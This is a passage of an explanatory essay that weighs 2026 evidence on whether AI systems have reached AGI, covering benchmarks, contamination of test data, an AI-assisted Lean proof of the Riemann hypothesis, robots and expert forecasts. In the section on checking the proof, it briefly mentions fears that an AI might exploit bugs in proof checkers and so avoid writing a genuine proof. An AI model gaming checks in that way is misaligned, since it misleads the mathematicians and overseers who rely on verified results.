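Chollet replied, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that developers may not use a harness built for the benchmark but may use general settings available to all their customers. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, but 99.9% seems a fairer measure of what a machine can do, since human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

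Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It turned the games into logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", in a statement that OpenAI published.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, each with an answer that a computer can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has research-level problems that could take a specialist weeks. Few people could do well on it, because the problems come from many fields and most mathematicians know only one or two well. In 2025, before Tier 4 came out, Epoch AI gave teams of mathematicians four and a half hours on a selection of FrontierMath problems, and the average team solved about 19%.

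When the Tier 4 mathematics test appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra then solved the one problem that no AI had managed, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated, meaning that its scores can no longer be used to tell strong systems apart.

These scores come from slightly different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Some early failures were therefore due to errors in the test. But if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the full set would equal only about 9% on the rest, so the errors explain very little of the rise.

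OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, which is a reason for some caution about its models' scores. The test also checks only the final answer, so a system can sometimes reach the right number by spotting a pattern it couldn't prove.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a task and records how long they take. It then gives AI systems the same tasks and fits a curve to their results. In simplified form the curve is:

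chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time.

The horizon has grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5 (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, and in May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

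A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs. When b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two working days, implies an 80% horizon of 4 hours. That matches the 80% figure for Mythos Preview in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If the same curve held at higher success rates, the 99% horizon would be only about ten minutes. Many offices would accept an employee who failed 1% of tasks of that length.

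The measure stops working when a system can do nearly all the tasks, because too few remain to show where it fails. In January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took eight hours or more. It had measured human times for just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 ranged from about 5 to 66 hours, and METR calls any reading above 16 hours on this task set unreliable. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, though she warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally.

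In November METR released a new version of its tests with much longer tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it about tenfold in a year.

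The new version also includes tasks that need judgement, and the models did much worse on them. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It is hard to train models for such work because no computer can check the results, and people may not know for years whether, for example, a research direction was a good choice.

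The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects to the measure's use of human time to represent difficulty. The objection is reasonable, since multiplying two long numbers takes a person minutes and a computer almost no time, while language models have failed at some tasks that take a person seconds. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. He also lists differences from real work that METR itself acknowledges. In METR's tests, for example, a computer marks the results, nobody else is involved, and a single mistake rarely ruins the whole task.

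Figures from inside AI companies suggest that these differences matter. Naam calculates that at 80% reliability, AI systems handle tasks of about 9 minutes in Google's own work and 16 minutes in OpenAI's. By his calculation, estimates based on METR's tests are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one. Some of the gap arises because METR timed people who were new to the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires, who lack the background that makes experienced staff faster. Naam reports that an expert may need only a tenth as long, but adjusting for that still leaves METR's estimates three or four times as long as the company figures. AI systems are also getting better at real work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' success on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23%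 in March to 46% in October.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Language models train on much of the internet, which includes many tests and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. Landgrebe and Smith cite Chunyuan Deng and colleagues, who hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could fill it in, which is hard to do without having seen the question. Landgrebe and Smith also cite a review of 55 studies, which concluded that no method detects contamination reliably in all cases.

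Contamination weakens a score as evidence because it raises the chance that a system without the ability would pass. Suppose a capable system passes a test 90% of the time, and an incapable one passes 5% of the time if the questions are new but 60% of the time if it has seen the answers:

likelihood ratio with new questions = 90% / 5% = 18

likelihood ratio with leaked answers = 90% / 60% = 1.5

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can repair real faults in open-source software, turned out to be badly flawed. Top systems scored near 80%, but OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. The company had checked 138 of the 500 problems, ones that a strong model often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of those, including tests that rejected correct repairs. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

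Memorised solutions raise the score, while tests that reject correct repairs lower it. About 82 of the 500 problems were flawed, so a system that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score around 84%. A score well above that could reflect memorised solutions rather than skill.

SWE-bench Pro, its intended replacement, has a weakness too. Landgrebe and Smith describe it as a test on private code, but Xiang Deng and colleagues, who created it in 2025, also included public code from open-source projects. They relied on the projects' restrictive licences to deter companies from training on that code. The scores of about 23% that Landgrebe and Smith quote come from the public part, and leading models did worse on the private code.

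Even a sound test can lose its value once people aim at it. This is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A company can train its models on problems like those in a well-known test, or try many versions and publish only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith report that some companies did the latter on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Time horizons have become a target as well. AI companies "have fought to outdo one another’s time-horizon scores", according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

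Landgrebe and Smith admit that all this helps their case less than it might seem. SWE-bench Verified overstated what models could do, they write, but that does not show that models lack the ability.

### Do fresh and private tests settle it?

The usual reply to worries about contamination is to use questions that no model can have seen. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only for tasks that the foundation has not published, and most of METR's tasks are also unpublished. This answers the charge of mere memorisation well, because Astra, for example, could not have looked up the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games and had to learn each one by playing it.

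The result also counts against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail on such tests. Their essay came out five weeks after Astra nearly completed one of the best-known tests with held-back tasks. They could correctly reply that the games, like chess, are closed worlds with fixed rules. But that would narrow their claim from saying that machines can't handle what is new to saying that they can't handle what is both new and open-ended.

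Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop developers from training models on similar tasks. Anthropic built Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 score with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what Anthropic did. Some of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore probably due to skill at that type of game, though such training may also have improved the model's broader abilities.

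Hidden games, unpublished mathematics and timed coding tasks nearly all have results that a computer can check, so keeping them private doesn't help measure how well a system does work that a computer can't check. METR's judgement tasks are a start on measuring that kind of work, but marking them depends on people's opinions, and there are few of them so far.

### "The AGI era"

When OpenAI launched Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on this as about the time AGI was created, and that "it might be about this model". Axios covered the launch in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang then wrote that "AGI has arrived". He heads Nvidia, which makes AI chips and is a major partner of OpenAI.

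*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, points out that neither man said what definition he was using. The society, which represents researchers in the field, compared Astra with the tests that people have proposed for general intelligence. Some of the evidence was strong, but for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, the society had only results from earlier GPT models. Astra's scores were also uneven, at 72.6% on a test of using a computer, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The society adds that a proof by another OpenAI model can't count towards Astra's abilities. This matters because AGI has to be one system, and a company can easily give the impression of one by listing the best results of several.

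Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks had made a more careful case in *Nature* in February, before Astra existed. They argued that general intelligence requires neither perfection nor every human ability, since no person has either. People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, and Chen and his colleagues concluded that current language models already qualify by that standard. The argument is persuasive against critics who demand that a machine never make a silly mistake. But other people can usually make up for one person's weaknesses, whereas all copies of a model share the same gaps. Those gaps matter more than one person's ignorance of chemistry if AGI means matching humans across nearly all cognitive tasks.

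Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived when machines acquired language, because people could then ask them to do an open-ended range of things. The AGI pioneers Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel disagree. Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than current ones from far less reading. Goertzel has used Astra and finds it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself.

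ARC Prize, whose test OpenAI had cited, wrote of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh says he is sure that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation, argues in the same article that no definition of AGI is stable enough to settle whether Astra qualifies. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that Astra's record scores rely on heavy tuning of its instructions. That complaint applies poorly to ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran that test itself.

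Marcus answered Huang by pointing to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on. They range from following the plot of a new film to writing a Pulitzer-quality book, and success at eight would be strong evidence of AGI. This standard is at least public and fixed in advance. It is also beyond any individual, because hardly anyone who could write the book could also make the Nobel-level scientific discovery on the list.

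### Which definitions current systems meet

| Definition of AGI | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Open-ended use of language (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes, for several years |
| Generally intelligent by the standards people apply to each other (Chen and colleagues) | Arguably yes |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Not shown |
| Matches an educated adult on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not shown: GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage |
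| Eight of the ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not shown |
| Learns any skill a human can, as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Not shown beyond one kind of game |
| Matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks | No, on present evidence |
| Does every task better and more cheaply than human workers (HLMI) | No |

OpenAI could do more to show whether Astra meets its definition of AGI. Its GDPval benchmark compares AI systems with professionals on samples of paid work, but the company published no GDPval result for Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's own agents complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks, so Astra doesn't yet seem to outperform humans at most paid work.

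Whether present systems meet the broad definition depends mainly on judgement and learning. "Nearly all" allows for a few failures, but a great many tasks, from editing a newspaper to running a clinic, involve judging what is worth doing. The verdicts also apply only to the models tested. OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 in November, and Google has released Gemini Neon, as Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196*, so the September results no longer describe the newest systems. Treating Opus 4.6's score of 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 as a lasting limit would have proved wrong within six months.

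## What AI systems do outside tests

Every problem in FrontierMath had a known answer before any AI system saw it. In 2026 AI systems also solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. Their record in paid work and in the physical world is much more mixed.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as an endless sum:

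ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend this function to nearly all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis says that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is ½. This limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true count is 78,498. If the hypothesis holds, the formula's error for primes up to x (above a few thousand) is always less than:

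√x × ln(x) / 8π

For a million, that is about 550.

The proof followed several months of other results. In July Alpöge used an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had shown that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros obey it, up from the previous best of 41.6%. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that there was "no pathway for any of these approaches" to the hypothesis itself. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about where the zeros can lie. Jonathan Keating, also at Oxford, had never expected to see the weaker statement proved in his lifetime, and he calls the proof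 of the full hypothesis "several orders of magnitude more shocking" (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*).

### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

In his four-page statement, Alpöge says serious work began on 6 October, the breakthrough came on 15 November and the proof of a more general version followed the next day, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar result for a simpler number system. Stepanov used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with a series of transformations, and that Claude determined how many the argument needed.

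Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes one of the central ideas, which is to construct objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. For example, a positive whole number divisible by 2^100 must be at least 2^100, so proving that it must also be smaller than 2^100 shows that no such number exists.

Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admitted that he hadn't mastered the parts Claude worked out and that his account of them might make no sense. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in choosing which ideas to explore. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes him comparing the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

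The proof is therefore poor evidence that an AI system can run a major research project alone. The August result is better evidence of that, although the mathematics was less important. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself check its approaches, while the people involved did little more than encourage it.

### How a computer checked the proof

Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, a mathematical statement works like a specification, and a proof is a program that meets it. A small component called the kernel checks each step against the basic rules of logic. It would reject a proof that treated a number as divisible by 8 because it is divisible by 4, however plausible the rest looked. Mathematicians had already used software of this kind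 on the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, two of the examples listed in Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

A valid Lean proof can still mislead people if it proves something other than the famous problem. OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October shows that this is a practical concern. In a blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warns readers to test AI-written Lean code before they rely on it. According to a passage of the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) shared on the social network Mathstodon, about 290 of OpenAI's theorems came with such code, and in around 38 cases it didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

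The day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" in his proof. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and it already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. The communities checked four things:

- Mathlib's statement really is the Riemann hypothesis.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
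- The code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accept the proof.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't assume its conclusion. One checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes and another in just over three.

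The remaining worry is that the checkers have a bug. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people feared that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an AI do this without being asked. He created one of the checkers that come with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that they can never accept a false proof. All the checkers would have to share a flaw for the result to be wrong, so an error is very unlikely.

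### Shorter versions, human understanding and the prize

Alpöge said a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long. Three days later he called this a joke and said much of the code was probably unnecessary. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real length at 60,000 pages. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a more readable version of about 300,000 lines and a compact one of about 76,000, less than half a percent of the original. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact version a day later, and that the software found no errors.

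People don't yet fully understand the proof. Rubinstein has outlined the main argument in 15 steps, but his 265-page draft of 22 November still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two other accounts are 1,155 and 1,687 pages long. AI did much of the work on both, and by the end of November nobody had independently reviewed either in full.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it matters less to the question of AGI, because finding a correct argument for an unsolved problem is a cognitive task whether or not the result counts as a proof. Explaining the argument well is also a cognitive task, though, and AI systems have not yet shown that they can do it in this case.

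The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, listed it as unsolved when Alpöge made his announcement. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years after publication. The institute therefore can't award the prize before late 2028, even if nobody finds an error.

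A human may also have solved the problem. Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, released an incomplete draft of a different proof on the same day as Alpöge. Masullo's former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, called the draft credible and without major gaps, but IANS reported that other mathematicians, with help from AI models, had found problems that Masullo would need to resolve.

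### What one proof shows about generality

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks people will remember the proof as the moment when AI overtook humans in perhaps their hardest mental activity. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI could solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

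The proof is strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that a proof would need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between areas. No training text contained the solution, so Claude can't have helped find it by recalling a memorised answer.

The proof is much weaker evidence about whether Claude's ability is general, because mathematics is one of the few fields in which a computer can check every attempt. Someone who thinks AI will eventually be able to do any cognitive task should have considered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis fairly likely at some point, but so should someone who thinks AI will master only tasks that a computer can check. The proof therefore gives neither person much reason to adopt the other's view.

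Still, unlike Deep Blue, Claude also has many other uses, including conversation and programming. But Alpöge's announcement didn't specify which version of Claude he used, so the model in public use may not have the same skill. Companies also choose which successes to announce, and a list of solved problems doesn't show how many the same systems failed to solve.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, in areas such as video production, architecture, game development and data analysis. The average project took a person almost 29 hours and cost over $600. The AI receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

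When the index launched in October 2025, the best system succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Some submissions had corrupted or missing files, and others were complete but looked amateurish. These projects are closer to real jobs than most benchmarks are, because the client wants a finished product and the grading isn't automated. But scores on other tests have risen so quickly since then that the 2.5% figure is not a guide to what systems can do in late 2026. The index also sets a high bar for each project, so a system could do nine-tenths of the work on every project and still score zero.

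In software, AI has increased the amount of code more than the number of finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. One likely reason is that people still have to decide what is worth making, test it and persuade someone to use it. If writing code takes 30% of the time on a project and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still takes 70% of the original time, so it goes only about 1.4 times as fast. The amount of code is therefore a poor measure of useful work, though the study doesn't show that AI writes bad code.

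### AI doing AI research

Research is harder for AI systems than most paid work because nobody can write a full brief in advance. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a general success rate, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. Still, the outcome fits METR's finding that models do much worse on work that needs judgement.

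The companies' figures are more impressive, but they are self-reported. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The second figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

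Both companies profit if investors believe such figures. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also about to list on the stock market when Alpöge finished his proof. But anyone with a computer can check the proof, so Anthropic's interests don't affect whether it is correct. Outsiders can't check in the same way what it means for Claude to "lead" a quarter of a company's research. The figures are reasonable evidence that AI now does much of the routine work in these laboratories, and weaker evidence that it can do the research itself.

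### Robots and household tasks

Robots have improved, but they are still far less capable in an ordinary home than most people. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its robot model π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The model could put dishes in a sink and tidy a bedroom, though it still made mistakes. That year's BEHAVIOR Challenge consisted of 50 household tasks in a detailed simulation, and the winning entry scored about 26%, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Newer systems may do better.

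Some of this gap has little to do with intelligence. A robot hand has a weaker sense of touch than a human hand, and a worn motor can make a robot fail at a task it planned well. The broad definition of AGI doesn't require manual skill, so a system could meet it without being able to fold a shirt. Failures in the home count as evidence against AGI only when they come from poor understanding, for example when a robot fails to predict that a glass near the edge of a table might fall.

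### LeCun and the 17-year-old driver

Yann LeCun thinks such failures do come from poor understanding. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he asks how a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, when machines need vastly more. He thinks people learn faster because they already have a model of how the world works, so a new driver knows that driving off a cliff would be disastrous without having to try it. LeCun doubts that training on text can produce such a model, because text contains only a small part of what people know about the physical world.

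He supports this with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the nerves from the eyes carry around two million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2×10^14 bytes

That is at least as much data as the text used to train a large language model, and a child gets it without reading. The calculation exaggerates the difference in useful information, since most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before. It also weakens the contrast with machines, because a 17-year-old learning to drive has already spent about 100,000 waking hours watching things move and moving among them.

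Driverless taxis show that machines can cope with city traffic. In April 2025, Waymo, Google's sister company, was already providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week with no one at the wheel. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, studied 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have on similar roads. Waymo has an obvious interest in that result, and its cars drive only in areas it has chosen and prepared for.

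The taxis are not evidence against LeCun's point about learning, because nobody has built a car that learns to drive as quickly as a person does. A teenager driving for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles. Waymo's cars covered more than 90,000 times that distance in the study alone, and they also rely on detailed maps and laser sensors. The ratio isn't a fair measure of how slowly the system learned, since much of that driving tested the system rather than trained it.

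GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games is better evidence against LeCun's argument, because it shows that a language model can learn some new things quickly, at least on a small grid of coloured squares. It is still unknown whether that ability extends to driving in traffic or working in a kitchen.

### Learning on the job

People who start a new job make many mistakes in the first week and far fewer after six months. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't improve in this way. It can keep notes and reread them, and its makers can later train a new version on what happened, but neither is quite the same as learning from experience.

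The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), compares this to teaching the saxophone with written notes. A student tries once and plays badly. The teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before her first try. No notes would be good enough for any of these students to play well.

The comparison is persuasive for skills that people can't easily put into words, such as knowing which of a manager's requests are urgent. It is less persuasive for programming or law, where written notes contain much of what a newcomer needs, and AI systems can now keep far longer notes than they could in 2025. But this gap affects nearly every job, so it is stronger evidence against calling present systems AGI than a failure at any single task.

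### Does uneven ability count against eventual AGI?

AGI has to match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and being very good at some doesn't make up for failing at others. A system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't learn a job over six months therefore doesn't qualify.

The same gaps are much weaker evidence about the future. Developers make the fastest progress where data is plentiful and success is easy to check, so early systems would be uneven even if AGI were achievable, and probably also if it were not. Because the pattern is about equally likely either way, observing it once should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether humans will eventually build AGI.

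The number of separate gaps matters more. Suppose AGI still needs three things: learning on the job, good judgement in open-ended work, and an understanding of physical surroundings. If someone gives each a 90% chance of eventually being achieved, and the three are independent, the chance of all three is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 73%

If a single advance would supply all three, the chance is 90%. LeCun's view implies something close to this, because he thinks machines mainly lack a good model of the world. He is pessimistic about language models, but if he is right about why AI systems fail, AGI needs fewer separate breakthroughs than the list of failures suggests.

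A gap that lasted through decades of well-funded work would be stronger evidence against eventual AGI. But people can also give up too early, as many did with self-driving cars in the late 2010s, a few years before the public began paying for rides in them.

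## What experts and forecasters believe

Most people can't judge whether the remaining gaps in AI's abilities will close, so they rely on experts. Nearly every survey asks those experts when AGI will arrive, and very few ask whether it ever will. The usual method of analysing the dates assumes that it will.

### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has run the largest expert surveys, contacting people who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. In October 2023, 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted responded. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and 1,714 of them estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible. Their combined estimates put the chance at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

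AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and about 10% replied. Removing people invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. They gave even odds of HLMI by 2042.

| Survey | People in the analysis | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of automating all occupations |
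|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The most recent respondents had not seen the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

### Why nobody in the results says "never"

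Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. Half the respondents received the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years. The other half received periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities. The team then fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls.

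One of those choices was to fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers. The cumulative curve of a gamma distribution always climbs towards 100%, so the published results imply that HLMI is certain to arrive eventually, whatever the respondents think. If a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 and 30% within 50 because she suspects that it is unachievable, her fitted curve will still approach 100%.

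The question's assumption that science continues without major disruption also sets aside many defeaters, such as a world war.

An older survey gives better evidence about whether HLMI will ever be built. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 170 experts when the probability of HLMI, under their easier definition, would reach given levels. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports median answers of 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Respondents could also answer "never". Seven of them (4%) did so for the 50% level, meaning they thought HLMI would probably never be built. Another 21 did so only for the 90% level. The remaining five-sixths were at least 90% confident that HLMI would eventually exist if science continued. But some of these experts had attended conferences about building AGI, which people who think AGI is impossible seldom attend.

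### Tasks and occupations

Grace and colleagues asked another 774 people when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116, compared with 2047 for every *task*. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the two dates should be close. The gap was more than 60 years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and 56 years in the 2024 survey.

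*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* offers two possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so those who answered the one about occupations may have allowed for wars and other disasters. To explain the whole gap, they would have had to expect a great many disasters. Suppose they gave HLMI a 90% chance by 2116 in an undisturbed world. To bring that down to 50%, they would need to think there was a 44% chance that some disruption would prevent it:

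0.90 × (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.50

The other explanation is that the question about occupations made people think about particular jobs. They first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon whose patient starts to bleed brings the difficulties to mind, whereas people can easily agree that machines will do "every task" without picturing any.

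Even the format of the question made a large difference. People asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away, while the answers of people asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. These differences make the dates very unreliable. They cast less doubt on the view that HLMI will exist eventually, since both dates in each comparison fall within about a century.

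### The 80% forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions about world events. In April and May 2026 the institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. As *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains, the AGI in this question had to be on sale and meet two conditions:

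- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both answered 80%. This is the most direct expert evidence on whether humans will build AGI. The institute's description does not mention telling respondents to ignore disasters, so the 80% should already account for wars and bans. The forecast also has a deadline, so the other 20% includes scenarios in which AGI arrives later, such as in 2110.

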